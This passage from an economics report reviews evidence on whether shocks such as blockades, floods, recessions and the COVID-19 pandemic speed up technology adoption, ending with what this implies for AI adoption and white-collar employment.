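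The term "mechanised spinning" includes machines that workers still turned by hand, as Pseudoerasmus (2016) points out in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, a post on an economic history blog. The use of these simpler machines helps to explain how so many firms could enter during a war. A jenny, for example, cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages.

Each extra spindle that a department had in 1812 because of the blockade led to about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. A jenny wore out in about ten years, so sunk costs in machinery cannot explain a gap that lasted 75 years. Juhász explains it by arguing that spinning became more productive where there was more of it, perhaps because workers and machine builders learned from each other.

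Two things weaken the case that a temporary shock created a competitive industry. First, France and Britain put tariffs on cotton goods after the war, so French spinners never again faced British yarn without protection. Because the tariffs applied to the whole country, they do not explain why the north stayed ahead of the south, but they may explain why the industry survived in either region. French cotton exports did grow after the war, which suggests that some firms could compete abroad. Second, some of the protected areas did not keep up with later technology. Normandy, which contains one of the two departments with the most spindles in 1812, still relied mostly on semi-automatic machines around the middle of the century, according to a historian quoted by Pseudoerasmus. The published version of the study, Juhász (2018), finds that areas with more spinning had higher industrial output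 per head up to the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

Productivity gains also lagged behind adoption. In *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer attribute this lag in the same industry to the need to reorganise production in factories. The blockade gave French firms time to do this. In an interview for the AEA's *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018), Juhász warns that the case for such protection applies only to countries behind the technological frontier, and that people and know-how now cross borders more easily.

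### Farms that lost their workers

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. Cotton planters in the region relied on Black labourers and sharecroppers, and machinery was a poor investment because these workers were paid little and had limited freedom to leave. Local planters in effect controlled the refugee camps, and Black people in many of the camps had to work under threat of violence. Many families left the area and did not return.

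*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) compares flooded and unflooded counties in a sample of 163 across four states. Between 1920 and 1930, the Black share of the population fell by 14% in flooded counties relative to the others, and the gap remained in 1970. Counties beside other large Southern rivers, which had not flooded, showed little sign of these changes.

Usable machines already existed for part of the work. Tractors were spreading through the wheat states in the 1920s, according to the economist Dongkyu Yang, and using them to plant and cultivate cotton cut labour by about 30%. But planters still needed people to pick the cotton and often hired them by the year, so a tractor saved the labour of workers they had to keep anyway.

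Flooded counties had clearly invested more in farm equipment by 1940, but their lead in tractors grew slowly, from about 0.01 per farm in 1930 to 0.04 in 1940, 0.17 in 1954 and 0.62 in 1970. Farms grew in size fastest in the 1950s and 1960s, as mechanical cotton pickers became widely available. The loss of labour seems to have made these counties readier to adopt the pickers when they arrived decades later. Hornbeck and Naidu acknowledge that other differences between the counties could have built up over such a long period.

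Unlike the London commuters, the planters had an old method that suited them, at their workers' expense. Land values did not jump after the flood, and planters tried hard to keep their workers, so they probably did not expect to gain from modernising. People who keep a technology they adopted under pressure were therefore not necessarily making a mistake by not adopting it sooner.

At the end of 1964, the United States closed the bracero programme, which had brought in Mexican farm workers for seasonal jobs, excluding almost half a million of them. In a 2018 article, the economists Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel compared states by how heavily their farms had depended on the programme, and detected no resulting rise in the wages or employment of American farm workers. A likely reason is that growers, like many farmers after the immigration quotas of the 1920s, changed how they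 farmed instead of raising wages to attract scarce workers. Some California growers already used a mechanical harvester for canning tomatoes, and its share of the state's processing tomato harvest rose from almost none to nearly all in about five years. For crops such as asparagus and strawberries, which had no comparable machine, production fell.

### Hybrid corn and oil

The effect of the 1936 drought on hybrid corn is harder to judge because the seed was already spreading at different speeds in different places. Griliches found that farmers switched faster where hybrids added more to their profits, and that seed companies arrived later in areas where they expected to sell less. Sutch argues that the drought sped up adoption because farmers saw hybrids survive near fields of ordinary corn that had failed. Iowa had the drought, but hybrids were also profitable there and companies sold them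 early, so both explanations fit its fast adoption. A convincing test would compare districts with the same expected profit from hybrids but different rainfall in 1936.

The oil shocks of the 1970s hit nearly everyone, so there is no obvious comparison group. New Things Under the Sun describes an attempt by John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson to measure the shocks' effect from national data. Their model assumes that output is made from labour and energy, each with its own technology, and that one is hard to substitute for the other. This lets them infer the level of energy technology from output per person and the share of spending that went on energy. Their estimate is flat until the oil shocks and then rises steadily, so that by 2020 a barrel of oil produced as much as three had in 1950.

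The timing is striking, but in a model with only two inputs, some other changes will show up as better technology. If a country closes steelworks and opens banks, it uses less energy per dollar of output even if no firm has adopted new technology. Much of the gain also came after energy prices had fallen again. Progress in labour-saving technology seems to have been slower while energy technology was improving. If the two are connected, the shock sped up energy technology partly at the expense of labour-saving technology.

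### Comparing the cases

| Case | What became scarce | Did a usable technology exist? | How long the shock lasted | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2016 | Cash | Yes, free and quick to set up | About three months | Higher use, and more new users each month, the following spring |
| London, 2014 | Usual train routes | Yes, other routes | Two days | Roughly 3–5% of affected commuters on a new route six working days later |
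| France, 1803–15 | Cheap British yarn | Yes, but few people had the skills | About a decade, then tariffs | More spinning in protected areas in 1887 |
| Mississippi, 1927 | Farm labour | Tractors, but not yet a practical cotton picker | One flood, but a lasting loss of workers | More equipment by 1940, much larger farms by the 1960s |
| Bracero programme, 1964 | Seasonal labour | For some crops | Permanent | Machine harvesting where machines existed |
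| Iowa, 1936 | Water | Yes | One growing season | Almost universal use by 1943, though the drought's share is unclear |
| Oil, 1970s | Cheap energy | Only in part | About a decade | Rising energy efficiency after prices fell |

Longer shocks did not always lead to more lasting adoption, because the cases differed in how much adopters had to learn or buy, and in how much they had to wait for others to do.

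The theory section's checklist has four conditions: the technology works, the shock acts on the real bottleneck, the shock lasts long enough, and adopters have money. Applying it to whole cases risks hindsight bias, because all seven are known for having changed something. Cases in which the same shock could have spurred adoption of two technologies are more useful. The end of the bracero programme removed workers from both tomatoes and strawberries, but only tomatoes, which had a working machine, mechanised. The flood took away labour for both cultivating and picking cotton, but farming did not change greatly until the mechanical picker was available. These contrasts are good evidence for the first condition, that the technology works.

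In two cases, evidence from before the shock suggests what was holding adoption back. France had spent years buying machines and hiring experts with modest results, so a lack of technical knowledge cannot have been the whole problem, and protection from British prices changed something that subsidies had not. In India, the wallet was free and easy to install before November 2016, but few shops outside the hubs used it. Cost is therefore unlikely to have been the obstacle, but a lack of other users may well have been.

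The best evidence for the third condition is the simulated one-month shortage in India, which produced less than a sixth of the actual gain. The fourth condition has hardly been tested, because most of these technologies were free or cheap. The cost of card terminals in India is only weak evidence that price would have mattered if they had been expensive.

### Where the evidence is thin

Most of these cases involve a tool with one purpose, such as a digital wallet for payments or a harvester for tomatoes, so users can soon tell whether it works. The same is true when an employee uses a chatbot to draft a letter. Redesigning a department around AI is more like the changes in French spinning or Southern cotton, where the full effects took decades.

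The shocks were also mostly local. Planters in flooded counties could buy tractors from factories outside the flooded area, and Indian shops could join a platform that its engineers could keep running without cash. A shock that hit every region and industry at once could leave adopters competing for the same equipment and advice, as American manufacturers did in the Second World War. Comparing regions can also overstate the national effect. If the blockade moved some spinning from the south of France to the north, the comparison counts that move twice, as a loss in the south and a gain in the north.

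Published studies probably make shocks look more powerful than they are. Researchers tend to study an event because something visibly changed, and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect. Suppose economists study 40 shocks, of which ten had a lasting effect on adoption. If nine of those ten studies are published, but only six of the other 30, then 60% of the published studies show a lasting effect, although only 25% of the shocks had one. The real numbers are unknown. The weak response of debit cards in India could easily have gone unreported, and it was published as part of a study about wallets.

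## Recessions: evidence from job advertisements, employment and investment

Economists study almost every recession, including those that changed nothing obvious about technology, so this research should suffer less from the bias towards dramatic events. Its results look contradictory. Firms invest less in recessions, including in computers. *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (Graetz and Michaels, 2017) found that computing and communications capital grows faster in booms and more slowly in recessions, and that this pattern was no weaker after 1985 than before. But Americans whose jobs a machine could do have tended to lose them in recessions, when firms were buying fewer machines.

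### Job advertisements after 2008

The best evidence that a recession can push firms towards new technology comes from job advertisements. Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, analysed nearly 100 million American ads from 2007 and 2010–15. The share that asked for some level of education rose from 34% to 57%. That rise alone is weak evidence of the recession's effect, because employers' use of online ads was changing too.

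Hershbein and Kahn compared 381 metropolitan areas. They predicted each area's job losses between 2006 and 2009 from its earlier mix of industries and how those industries fared nationally, which excludes purely local causes such as people moving away. They then compared an area at the 90th percentile of predicted losses, roughly where Detroit falls, with one at the 10th, roughly where Pittsburgh falls. In 2007, about a third of job ads in both cities had an education requirement. By 2010, the share had risen almost ten percentage points more in Detroit than in Pittsburgh. Detroit's requirements stayed high through 2015, although unemployment in both cities had returned to its earlier level.

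The average gap was smaller. For ads in the same occupation, the table shows how much more requirements had risen since 2007 in a hard-hit area than in a lightly hit one, in percentage points.

| Requirement in the ad | 2010 | 2012 | 2013 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 5.3 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Experience | 4.9 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Cognitive skills | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Computer skills | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.3 (not significant) |

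Nearly half of the overall effect came from firms that raised their own requirements. Almost as much came from a change in which firms were advertising, as some stopped after 2007 and more demanding ones started. Some of this change may be the "cleansing effect" of weak firms closing.

Workplaces in hard-hit areas also invested more in computers. Between 2006 and 2012, they added about 1.5 more personal computers per pre-recession employee than workplaces in lightly hit areas. That gap is implausibly large, which Hershbein and Kahn attribute partly to a few extreme values. Without those values, the gap is smaller but still significant until 2012. In hard-hit areas, job requirements also rose 30 to 50% more at firms that invested heavily than at firms that invested little.

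The ads show what employers asked for, not whom they hired. They also can't show whether requirements in different areas were already diverging before 2007, although employment and computer purchases were not diverging then. Higher requirements don't prove that firms automated anything, since a company that moves its routine work overseas may also want more skilled staff at home.

### Were employers just being picky?

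When many people are looking for work, an employer can ask for a degree and still fill the job. *Upskilling* (Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, 2020) estimates that the increase in unemployed workers explains 18 to 25% of the rise in skill requirements between 2007 and 2010. *Downskilling* (2016), by the same economists, finds that requirements fell as the labour market improved from 2010 to 2014. For each percentage-point fall in local unemployment, the share of jobs requiring a bachelor's degree fell by about 0.27 points.

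To test whether scarce labour led employers to lower their job requirements, Modestino and colleagues used the American fracking boom, which gave workers in some places better options. Local employers that had no connection to gas and sold mostly to customers elsewhere also lowered their requirements. They conclude that the recovery reversed much of the recession's increase in requirements.

Hershbein and Kahn reply that this conclusion relies heavily on the dip in 2012. If pickiness were the main cause, the gap between areas should have kept shrinking as their unemployment rates converged, but it widened again for education and experience requirements. The estimated effect of pickiness also looks too small. Unemployment rose about two points more in hard-hit areas, which at Modestino and colleagues' rate would add only half a point to the share of jobs requiring a degree. That isn't directly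 comparable with the five-point rise in ads with any education requirement, but the difference is large. Pickiness probably explains less than half of the increase, and some lasting change in how firms worked probably explains much of the rest.

### Routine jobs that did not come back

*Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020), by Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, examines employment in American routine occupations, such as clerical work and assembly, in which people mostly follow set procedures. Hershbein and Kahn, summarizing an earlier version, report that the vast majority of the decline in middle-skill employment occurred during recessions, and that only these occupations had "jobless recoveries", in which output recovers but employment does not. Total American employment grew by a little over 5% in the two years after recessions that ended before 1990, but by just under 1% in the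 two years after later ones.

The later period contains only three recessions, those of 1991, 2001 and 2007–09. Middle-skill workers are also concentrated in manufacturing and construction, which shrink in most recessions whatever technology is available. A deep fall in routine employment during a slump is therefore to be expected, but the mix of industries does not explain why routine employment failed to recover afterwards.

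Graetz and Michaels tested the technological explanation abroad, where firms could buy the same machines, using data on 71 recessions in 17 developed countries from 1970 to 2011. The American pattern appeared in their data too, but across the developed world GDP recovered more slowly after 1985 while employment did not recover significantly more slowly. Industries with more routine work, or more jobs that robots could do, had no worse recoveries than before. However, industries that relied heavily on computing had slower job growth in the first year of recent recoveries, though not in the second.

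Some of these estimates are imprecise, and the annual data blur the timing of recessions. Even so, this is the most serious criticism of Jaimovich and Siu. If automation plus a slump were enough to produce jobless recoveries, Europe should have had them too. Something particular to the United States must matter, perhaps weaker unions or extended unemployment benefits, as other economists have proposed.

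Hershbein and Kahn also found that only some kinds of routine jobs declined in hard-hit areas relative to lightly hit ones. Routine manual workers, such as machine operators, suffered more layoffs in hard-hit areas, and their employment stayed low. Routine office and sales jobs showed no such relative decline, but employers asked for more skills in these jobs, and pay rose modestly.

### Slumps that set technology back

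Other research suggests that bad slumps delay adoption for years. In Amador's model, if productivity falls far enough, firms abandon a technology that is not obsolete because it is no longer worth its running cost. Amador's example is the supersonic airliner after the 1973 oil shock. Each firm that abandons the technology also produces less, which lowers demand for other firms' products and gives them less reason to keep the technology. When conditions improve, firms that abandoned it have to pay the adoption cost again to resume using it.

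Amador found lasting abandonment in the historical data without having to decide in advance which shocks counted as large, which removes one possible source of bias. But the data cover shocks to productivity, many of which were not ordinary recessions, and because the figures are national, they can't show why any particular firm abandoned a technology.

Studies of the years after 2008 found similar damage. Diego Anzoategui, Diego Comin and colleagues reported in 2019 that technologies spread faster in booms than in slumps. They attributed a significant part of the productivity slowdown after the crisis to the fall in demand, which had discouraged research and adoption. Tighter credit also contributed to the slowdown. Romain Duval, Gee Hee Hong and Yannick Timmer found that firms with weak finances before the crisis had slower productivity growth after it than stronger firms, especially in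 countries where credit tightened most. The weaker firms also cut back more on intangible investment, such as research and software.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the job-advertisement study, which measured only differences between places. Suppose firms in each of two cities normally buy 100 computers a year. In a recession, purchases fall to 80 in the harder-hit city and 70 in the other. Comparing the two would suggest that the deeper slump led firms to buy ten extra computers, even though purchases fell in both cities.

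### Do firms use what they already have?

Firms in a slump may make fuller use of technology they already own while buying less new technology, which could also reconcile the findings. A company might buy scheduling software in a boom but keep its scheduling clerks because business is good and layoffs are unpleasant, then let them go when orders fall. Displacement would then peak in recessions, even though firms bought the technology earlier.

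This is probably not the whole explanation, because hard-hit areas bought more computers than lightly hit ones. The timing leaves some doubt, however. The gap in computers was already visible in 2008, so firms may have ordered some of the machines before the worst of the slump. Hershbein and Kahn also compared each firm's average investment in 2010–14 with its average in 2002–06, which does not show the year of purchase.

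Cost may explain the evidence better. A personal computer costs little compared with a salary, so a firm can buy one even in a bad year if it lets fewer people do the work. The lasting losses in Amador's data came mainly from technologies that need a lot of capital. On this view, a slump encourages firms to reorganise around cheap tools and put off buying expensive ones. But this explanation is a guess made after seeing the results, and none of these studies measured how intensively firms used the equipment they had.

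### Forecasts of the next recession

In August 2025, Murat Tasci, an economist at JPMorgan, applied this history to AI. He thinks the next recession might bring "large-scale displacement" in non-routine cognitive occupations, which include scientists, engineers, designers and lawyers (Ma, 2025, *This unprecedented shift in unemployment suggests AI could strand white-collar knowledge workers*). Employment in these occupations barely fell in earlier recessions. They now make up nearly 45% of American employment, up from 30% in the early 1980s, so a jobless recovery among them would be a much bigger problem than it used to be.

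Tasci, quoted in Axios' *The next jobs downturn could mean an AI-induced purge*, makes the opportunity-cost argument that firms lose less by reorganising when sales are poor. Axios adds that American manufacturing employment fell by 26% between 2000 and 2019, most steeply around the recessions of 2001 and 2008. Automation was one reason, but Chinese imports were also growing quickly in those years.

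Gita Gopinath, then second-in-command at the International Monetary Fund, similarly warned in a 2024 speech that firms invest in automation in good times but keep workers they may not need, then let them go in a downturn. Her argument applies the "use what you have" idea to AI.

Non-routine cognitive workers have recently overtaken non-routine manual workers, such as carers and kitchen staff, as a share of the unemployed. Tasci calls this change "ominous", but the cognitive workers' share would have risen anyway as the group grew. If they always had half the unemployment risk of everyone else, their share of the unemployed would rise from about 18% to 29% as their share of the workforce rose from 30% to 45%. White-collar layoffs in the next recession would not prove automation either. Foote and Ryan, in *Labor-Market Polarization Over the Business Cycle*, found that even high-skill workers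 suffered in earlier recessions, particularly the last two they studied.

The history also gives the forecast only limited support. Jobless recoveries are an American pattern, so there is little reason to expect the same result in Germany or France. After 2008, the office jobs most exposed to computers became more demanding in hard-hit areas instead of disappearing. AI could be different, because it can do some of the analytical work that employers were then asking people to take on.

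Some evidence from 2026 suggests that the conditions for a test are in place. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described an American labour market with almost no job creation and few layoffs, which he thought could be especially vulnerable to a negative shock. He also attributed the start of the recent rise in productivity growth partly to the tight labour market after the pandemic, which led firms to invest in labour-saving technology. That would fit a cycle in which firms buy tools when workers are scarce and cut staff later, but it is also evidence that firms don't need a recession to start automating.

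### Why a subscription is different from a robot

AI fits the "use what you have" case better than robots did. Suppose a firm employs 100 office workers at $80,000 a year each and pays $500 a year per worker for AI access. The AI costs $50,000 a year, less than one employee, and the firm doesn't need a loan to pay for it. Many firms have also paid for more AI than they use. Yotzov and colleagues found that the executives they surveyed used AI only lightly, so firms have a lot of room to use it more without buying anything.

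But the subscription is only part of the cost. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, notes that people may have to check all of a model's work even if it is right 99% of the time. A firm that has just cut its staff has fewer people to check it, and may not have the money to redesign the work so that it needs less checking. Tight credit could therefore still hold back the complementary investment even if every firm can afford the software.

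An AI subscription is also easy to cancel. In Amador's model, the cost of adopting a technology again discourages firms from abandoning it in a mild slump. That deterrent is missing when a firm has barely built AI into its work, so a recession could lead some firms to use AI more intensively and others to cancel it.

A recession's effect on AI adoption also depends on its cause. Barr describes a scenario in which demand for AI is too low to justify the enormous investment in it, causing financial stress as overbuilt railways did in the nineteenth century. A recession that began this way might leave AI companies short of money and force them to raise prices or limit access. Firms would then have a stronger reason to save labour, but AI would cost them more or be harder to get.

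### What layoffs blamed on AI can show

A company that attributes layoffs to AI may be telling the truth, but it also has a reason to blame AI, which sounds better to investors than falling sales. It may also be cutting jobs because it expects AI to do the work later, before it knows whether AI can do it. Announcements can also understate the effect, since a firm that stops replacing people who leave has no layoffs to announce. Barr cites a New York Fed survey in which some firms using AI reported lower hiring plans and limited layoffs, while a much larger share planned to retrain their staff.

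The recovery would be more informative than the layoffs about whether AI is replacing workers, because the job losses look the same during the recession either way. Suppose demand falls by 10% and a firm cuts its staff from 100 to 90. When demand returns, each remaining worker has to produce about 11% more, or the firm has to hire again. If AI supplies the extra output, the ten jobs are permanently lost; otherwise, the firm rehires.

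Even if employers do not rehire after a recession, the cause may not be AI, as the dispute over earlier jobless recoveries shows. A stronger test would repeat Hershbein and Kahn's comparison across areas, using records of AI use. It would check whether hours of AI use per remaining employee rose more in harder-hit areas and whether output there recovered without the lost jobs returning.

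## The COVID-19 pandemic: surveys and usage records

Unlike in earlier recessions, governments closed offices, shops and clinics in 2020, so people had an immediate reason to replace face-to-face meetings with digital tools where they could. For a few tools, six years of records support consultants' early claim that years of technological change had happened in weeks. But surveys of firms suggest that much advanced technology spread more slowly than it would have without the pandemic.

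COVID-19 reached almost every firm and household at once, so researchers could rarely use the comparison between exposed and unexposed places that they had used to study India's cash shortage. They mostly compared the same activity before and after the pandemic began, or asked managers what they did and why.

### Remote work

*SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports from a monthly online survey that Americans worked from home on about 60% of paid workdays in the spring of 2020 and about 26% in July 2026. HCAMag's *New study shows work from home is settling down* puts the share before the pandemic at under 5%. Barrero and colleagues calculate that the rise equals almost 40 years of growth at the pre-pandemic pace. At that pace, the share would have reached today's level only around 2060, so it makes little practical difference whether we say the pandemic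 brought forward decades of growth or caused a lasting rise.

In each of the survey's four education groups, the share of days worked at home in 2026 is between 55% and 61% of its 2020 average. Barrero and colleagues describe these rates as stabilising since about 2023. That description fits people with a four-year degree slightly less well, since their share fell from 34.8% in 2023 to 30.8% in the first part of 2026, while the share among those with no education beyond high school barely changed. Single months are a poor guide to the trend because the national figure is volatile. *Work from Home Rate* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2026) reports 27.3% in December 2025, 24.5% in January and 26.9% in March.

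Sources also disagree about how much work is done from home. *How Many People Work From Home?* (Decker, 2026) reports a share of almost 29% in online surveys, but only 19.8% of days in the government's time-use survey and 14.3% of hours in its main employment survey. *Measuring Work from Home* (Buckman, Barrero and colleagues, 2025) found that such gaps shrink greatly once the surveys use the same definitions and cover the same people, and put the share at a quarter of workdays. But *Despite return-to-office-crackdowns, remote work is alive and well* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites census data showing that only 22% of workers worked from home at all in 2025. Unless the two sources cover very different people, 22% of workers can hardly account for a quarter of workdays.

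The pre-pandemic figure comes from the time-use survey, so the fairest comparison takes the later figure from the same survey. By that measure, the rise is still several-fold, but it is equivalent to closer to 30 than 40 years of earlier growth.

The tools for remote work were on sale well before 2020, but most employers lacked experience of managing people at home, and a lone remote worker misses what colleagues decide in informal conversations at the office. In March 2020 whole teams went home together, which dealt with both problems, and they stayed there for months. Like the London Underground strike, this was a forced trial, but it lasted long enough for people to buy equipment and learn new routines. Employers and employees seem to have reached a stable compromise. Since mid-2022 the amount of remote work employers plan has roughly matched the amount that happens, and employees would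 like about half a day a week more.

The share of wage and salary workers who could work at home also seems to have risen, from about 29% in 2017–18 to 36.9% in 2024–25, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *36.9 percent of wage and salary workers could work at home*. Much of that increase probably reflects a change in what employers allow.

Counting days at home also misses some use of the technology. *Remote Work from the Office* (Emanuel and Harrington, 2026) reports that college-educated Americans spend roughly half of their office days entirely on video calls or working alone, mainly because their teammates are elsewhere.

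### Telemedicine

Doctors could have held video appointments long before 2020, but payment rules gave most of them little reason to. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, generally paid for a video appointment only if the patient lived in a rural area and travelled to an approved site such as a clinic. Most patients therefore could not take the appointment from home, which is the main advantage of video.

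In March 2020 the government let Medicare pay for remote appointments with patients anywhere, including at home, at the same rate as in-person visits. Medicare also covered some ordinary telephone calls, and the government told doctors it would not penalise them for using consumer video apps that fell short of the usual privacy standards. Most states relaxed the rule that a doctor must hold a licence in the state where the patient is.

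Remote visits under Medicare rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to nearly 53 million in 2020. Almost half of Medicare patients had at least one in the spring of 2020. By the end of 2023, about one in eight had one in a given quarter, far fewer than at the peak but far more than before the pandemic.

The rules, the closed clinics and the fear of infection all changed in the same month, so we can't tell from the jump in telehealth use which mattered most. The later decline is more informative, because use fell by about three-quarters from its peak even though Congress kept extending the Medicare payment rules. Most of the surge therefore came from patients who had no alternative. The remaining use may depend on the rules. Congress has mostly renewed the Medicare rules for short periods and briefly let them lapse in autumn 2025, and many states have let their licensing waivers expire. Continued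 use is therefore not yet clear evidence that a habit can last after the shock that started it has ended.

### Online shopping

Online shopping had no comparable barrier. Most people already had an account with some retailer, and the pandemic mainly took away the option of shopping in person, which pushed hesitant customers to try buying online, especially for groceries. According to the Census Bureau, the online share of American retail sales rose from about 11% at the end of 2019 to about 16% in the second quarter of 2020. It fell two or three percentage points in 2021 as shops reopened, then returned to about 16% by 2025.

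In the years before the pandemic the share had been growing by nearly one point a year. Continuing at that rate from 11% gives about 16% by the middle of 2025, which is where it was. The pandemic seems to have pulled several years of growth forward, after which the old trend caught up. (If growth would have slowed anyway as the market matured, some of today's level is a lasting gain. A straight line can't rule that out.)

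| Technology and measure | Before | Peak in 2020 | Latest figure here | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work, share of US workdays | about 5% | about 60% | about 26% in July 2026, or 20% in the time-use survey | Lasting rise, with a larger temporary spike |
| Telemedicine, share of Medicare patients using it in a quarter | very low | almost half | about one in eight in late 2023 | Lasting rise so far, with a larger temporary spike |
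| Online shopping, share of US retail sales | about 11% | about 16% | about 16% in 2025 | Pull-forward |

### Four patterns in the trade press

*Diffusion of digital technologies in the face of external shocks* (Shcherbakov, Privorotskaya and Vishnevskiy, 2023) covers a wider range of technologies. It counts how often English-language business media and company press releases mentioned nine groups of digital tools between 2018 and early 2022, and sorts the results into four patterns.

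| Pattern | Technology | Change in mentions, 2020 | Change in mentions, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | Business continuity services | +215% | +2% |
| Shock | Video conferencing | +157% | −12% |
| Shock | Telemedicine | +74% | +24% |
| Moderate | E-commerce | +15% | +6% |
| Moderate | Online entertainment | +10% | −4% |
| Delayed | Digital logistics | +28% | +10% |
| Delayed | Digital currencies | +120% | +52% |
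| Negative | Biometrics | −17% | +10% |
| Negative | Cybersecurity | −20% | +22% |

Adoption jumped most for tools that people used directly to cope with lockdowns, and of these, telemedicine kept its gains best. Shcherbakov and colleagues plausibly suggest that adoption in logistics took longer because companies first had to adapt the technology to new conditions.

But mentions measure attention, which can move differently from use. Mentions of e-commerce fell by 11% in 2019, when online sales were growing steadily. Mentions of cybersecurity fell in 2020, perhaps only because journalists had more urgent things to write about. The "delayed" pattern is the least convincing, because the study cannot separate a late effect of the pandemic from something else that happened later. For example, cryptocurrency prices rose enormously in late 2020 and 2021, which would have led the business press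 to publish many articles about digital currencies in any case.

### The German survey

The most careful study of whether firms adopted advanced technology faster is a German survey by Arntz and colleagues. Between October 2021 and July 2022, interviewers telephoned production managers and general managers at 3,003 establishments (single sites, called "firms" here) chosen to represent the whole economy. They asked about "frontier" technology, meaning equipment developed since the late 2000s that largely runs itself and is fully connected to the firm's central computer system.

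This definition includes cloud computing, chatbots, automated marketing, smart robots and machines that predict when they will need maintenance, but excludes ordinary personal computers and conventional industrial robots. About a quarter of the frontier office investments that managers named involved AI.

Managers named their firm's most important frontier investment since 2016 and said whether it came before or during the pandemic. If it came during the pandemic, they also said whether the pandemic was the reason. Just over 6% of firms a year made such an investment in office technology before the pandemic. The rate fell to 3.6% during the pandemic, and managers gave the pandemic as the reason for only half of those investments. For production technology, the rate fell from 3% to 0.5%, and almost no firm gave the pandemic as a reason.

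Firms also changed what they spent money on. Tools for remote work and communication made up little more than 10% of office investments before the pandemic, but more than half of those that firms made because of it. The shares going to cloud computing and e-commerce fell slightly. Software for management, product design and data analysis fell from over 15% of earlier investments to almost none of the pandemic-driven ones.

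The new tools helped. Firms that invested because of the pandemic increased the share of their staff working from home by about 21 percentage points more than similar firms that had not invested. They also seem to have put fewer employees on short-time work, the German scheme in which the state subsidises wages when firms cut hours, though that estimate is weaker after accounting for how hard the pandemic hit each firm.

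### Reconstructing a Germany without COVID

To conclude that the pandemic slowed adoption, Arntz and colleagues had to estimate what firms would have done without it. They made two estimates, both concerning the share of a firm's office equipment that is frontier technology. That share rose by an average of 3 percentage points between 2016 and 2022.

They first calculated how much each kind of investment had contributed. About 25.6% of firms invested before the pandemic, and investing was associated with a 12.5-point rise in a firm's frontier share, so those investments added 3.2 points to the average. Investments during the pandemic added only 0.64. The pre-pandemic period lasted about 3.5 years and the pandemic period about 2.1, so investment at the old rate would have added 1.91 points during the pandemic, about 1.28 more than it did. Firms had been adding 0.9 points a year before the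 pandemic, so they lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of normal investment and made about eight months' worth in 2.1 years.

The other estimate uses a 2016 survey in which some of the same firms said how much frontier technology they expected to have five years later.

| Contribution to the change in frontier share of office technology, percentage points | What happened | If earlier investment had continued | If firms had followed their 2016 plans |
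|---|---|---|---|
| Change expected without any investment | −0.84 | −0.84 | – |
| Before the pandemic | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.53 |
| During the pandemic | 0.64 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| Total | 3.00 | 4.28 | 5.64 |

The two methods give similar losses, which is reassuring, although plans tend to be optimistic and only a few hundred firms answered both surveys.

Arntz and colleagues also looked directly at whether the pandemic led firms to invest. About 10% of firms made some frontier office investment because of it, and each such investment was associated with a rise of about 5 points, or an average of 0.5 points across all firms. In an earlier version of the paper, they explain that the true effect is probably smaller, because these firms had ambitious plans as early as 2016 and might have invested anyway, and because the figure ignores projects that other firms cancelled.

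The headline investment rates include only each firm's most important investment, so a firm that installed a major system in 2018 and something smaller in 2020 counts only in the earlier period. With the secondary investments that managers reported included, the rate for frontier office technology does not fall. About 7.2% of firms a year invested in it before the pandemic and 7.7% during it. This count is biased towards the pandemic period, because interviewers asked specifically about extra investments during the pandemic but not about repeated ones before it. For production technology, the rate still drops, from 3.3% to 1.8%.

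The claim that firms invested half as often is weakly supported for offices and better supported for factories. The estimated loss of 1.4 years is more reliable because it depends on both the number of investments and how much they changed a firm's equipment, and many of the pandemic investments were minor additions.

The estimate still assumes that investment would have followed a straight line without the pandemic. Firms that the pandemic hit harder did not invest noticeably more or less than others, so comparing the two groups does not support the estimate. Arntz and colleagues take this to mean that general uncertainty and weak demand affected all firms. That would fit the value of waiting, but another nationwide change at the same time would produce the same pattern.

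The plans firms reported in 2022 show little sign of a rebound. On average, firms expected to raise their frontier office share by 5.7 points over the next five years, almost exactly what the 2016 group had expected. A backlog of postponed projects should have led them to plan a larger increase than usual.

### Surveys that found a push

Gathmann, Kagerl and colleagues (2023), in *The Pandemic Push*, reached a very different conclusion about the same country. They surveyed about 2,000 German firms in February 2021. Roughly two in three had invested in digital technology in the first year of the pandemic, and about half had done so because of it. Among all firms, 29% said the pandemic had sped up the spread of digital technology in their business, and 2% said it had slowed the spread.

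The investments were mostly modest. About 59% of firms bought hardware such as laptops or cameras, 40% got communication software such as Microsoft Teams or Zoom, and 36% set up remote access. Managers seem to have distinguished between buying these things and making technological progress, since many more of them invested because of the pandemic than thought it had accelerated that progress. Among firms with at least 200 employees, 80% reported an acceleration, compared with 24% of those with fewer than ten.

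*Creative Disruption* (Barth, Bryson and Dale-Olsen, 2022) reports a November 2020 survey of nearly 7,000 firms in Norway. About 41% had adopted new technology other than video-meeting software because of the pandemic, 38% had postponed some, and 21% had done both. Of the adopters, 85% chose new digital tools, 5% automation and 1% robots.

Most of this adoption was permanent and most of it was unplanned, as Barth and colleagues stress, but only 37% of adopters described a change that was both. As a share of all firms, about 14% adopted something temporarily, 12% brought forward a permanent change they had already planned, and 15% made or were about to make a permanent change they had not planned. These three similar-sized groups correspond to what this report calls a spike, a pull-forward and a possible lasting rise. The permanence is also a prediction, which managers made after only nine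 months.

More productive firms were more likely to adopt new technology, and less productive firms were more likely to postpone it. The published version, *Creative disruption* (2026), finds the same divide between firms with more and less knowledge capital. An average across firms can therefore hide a widening gap between the leaders and the firms that fall behind their own plans.

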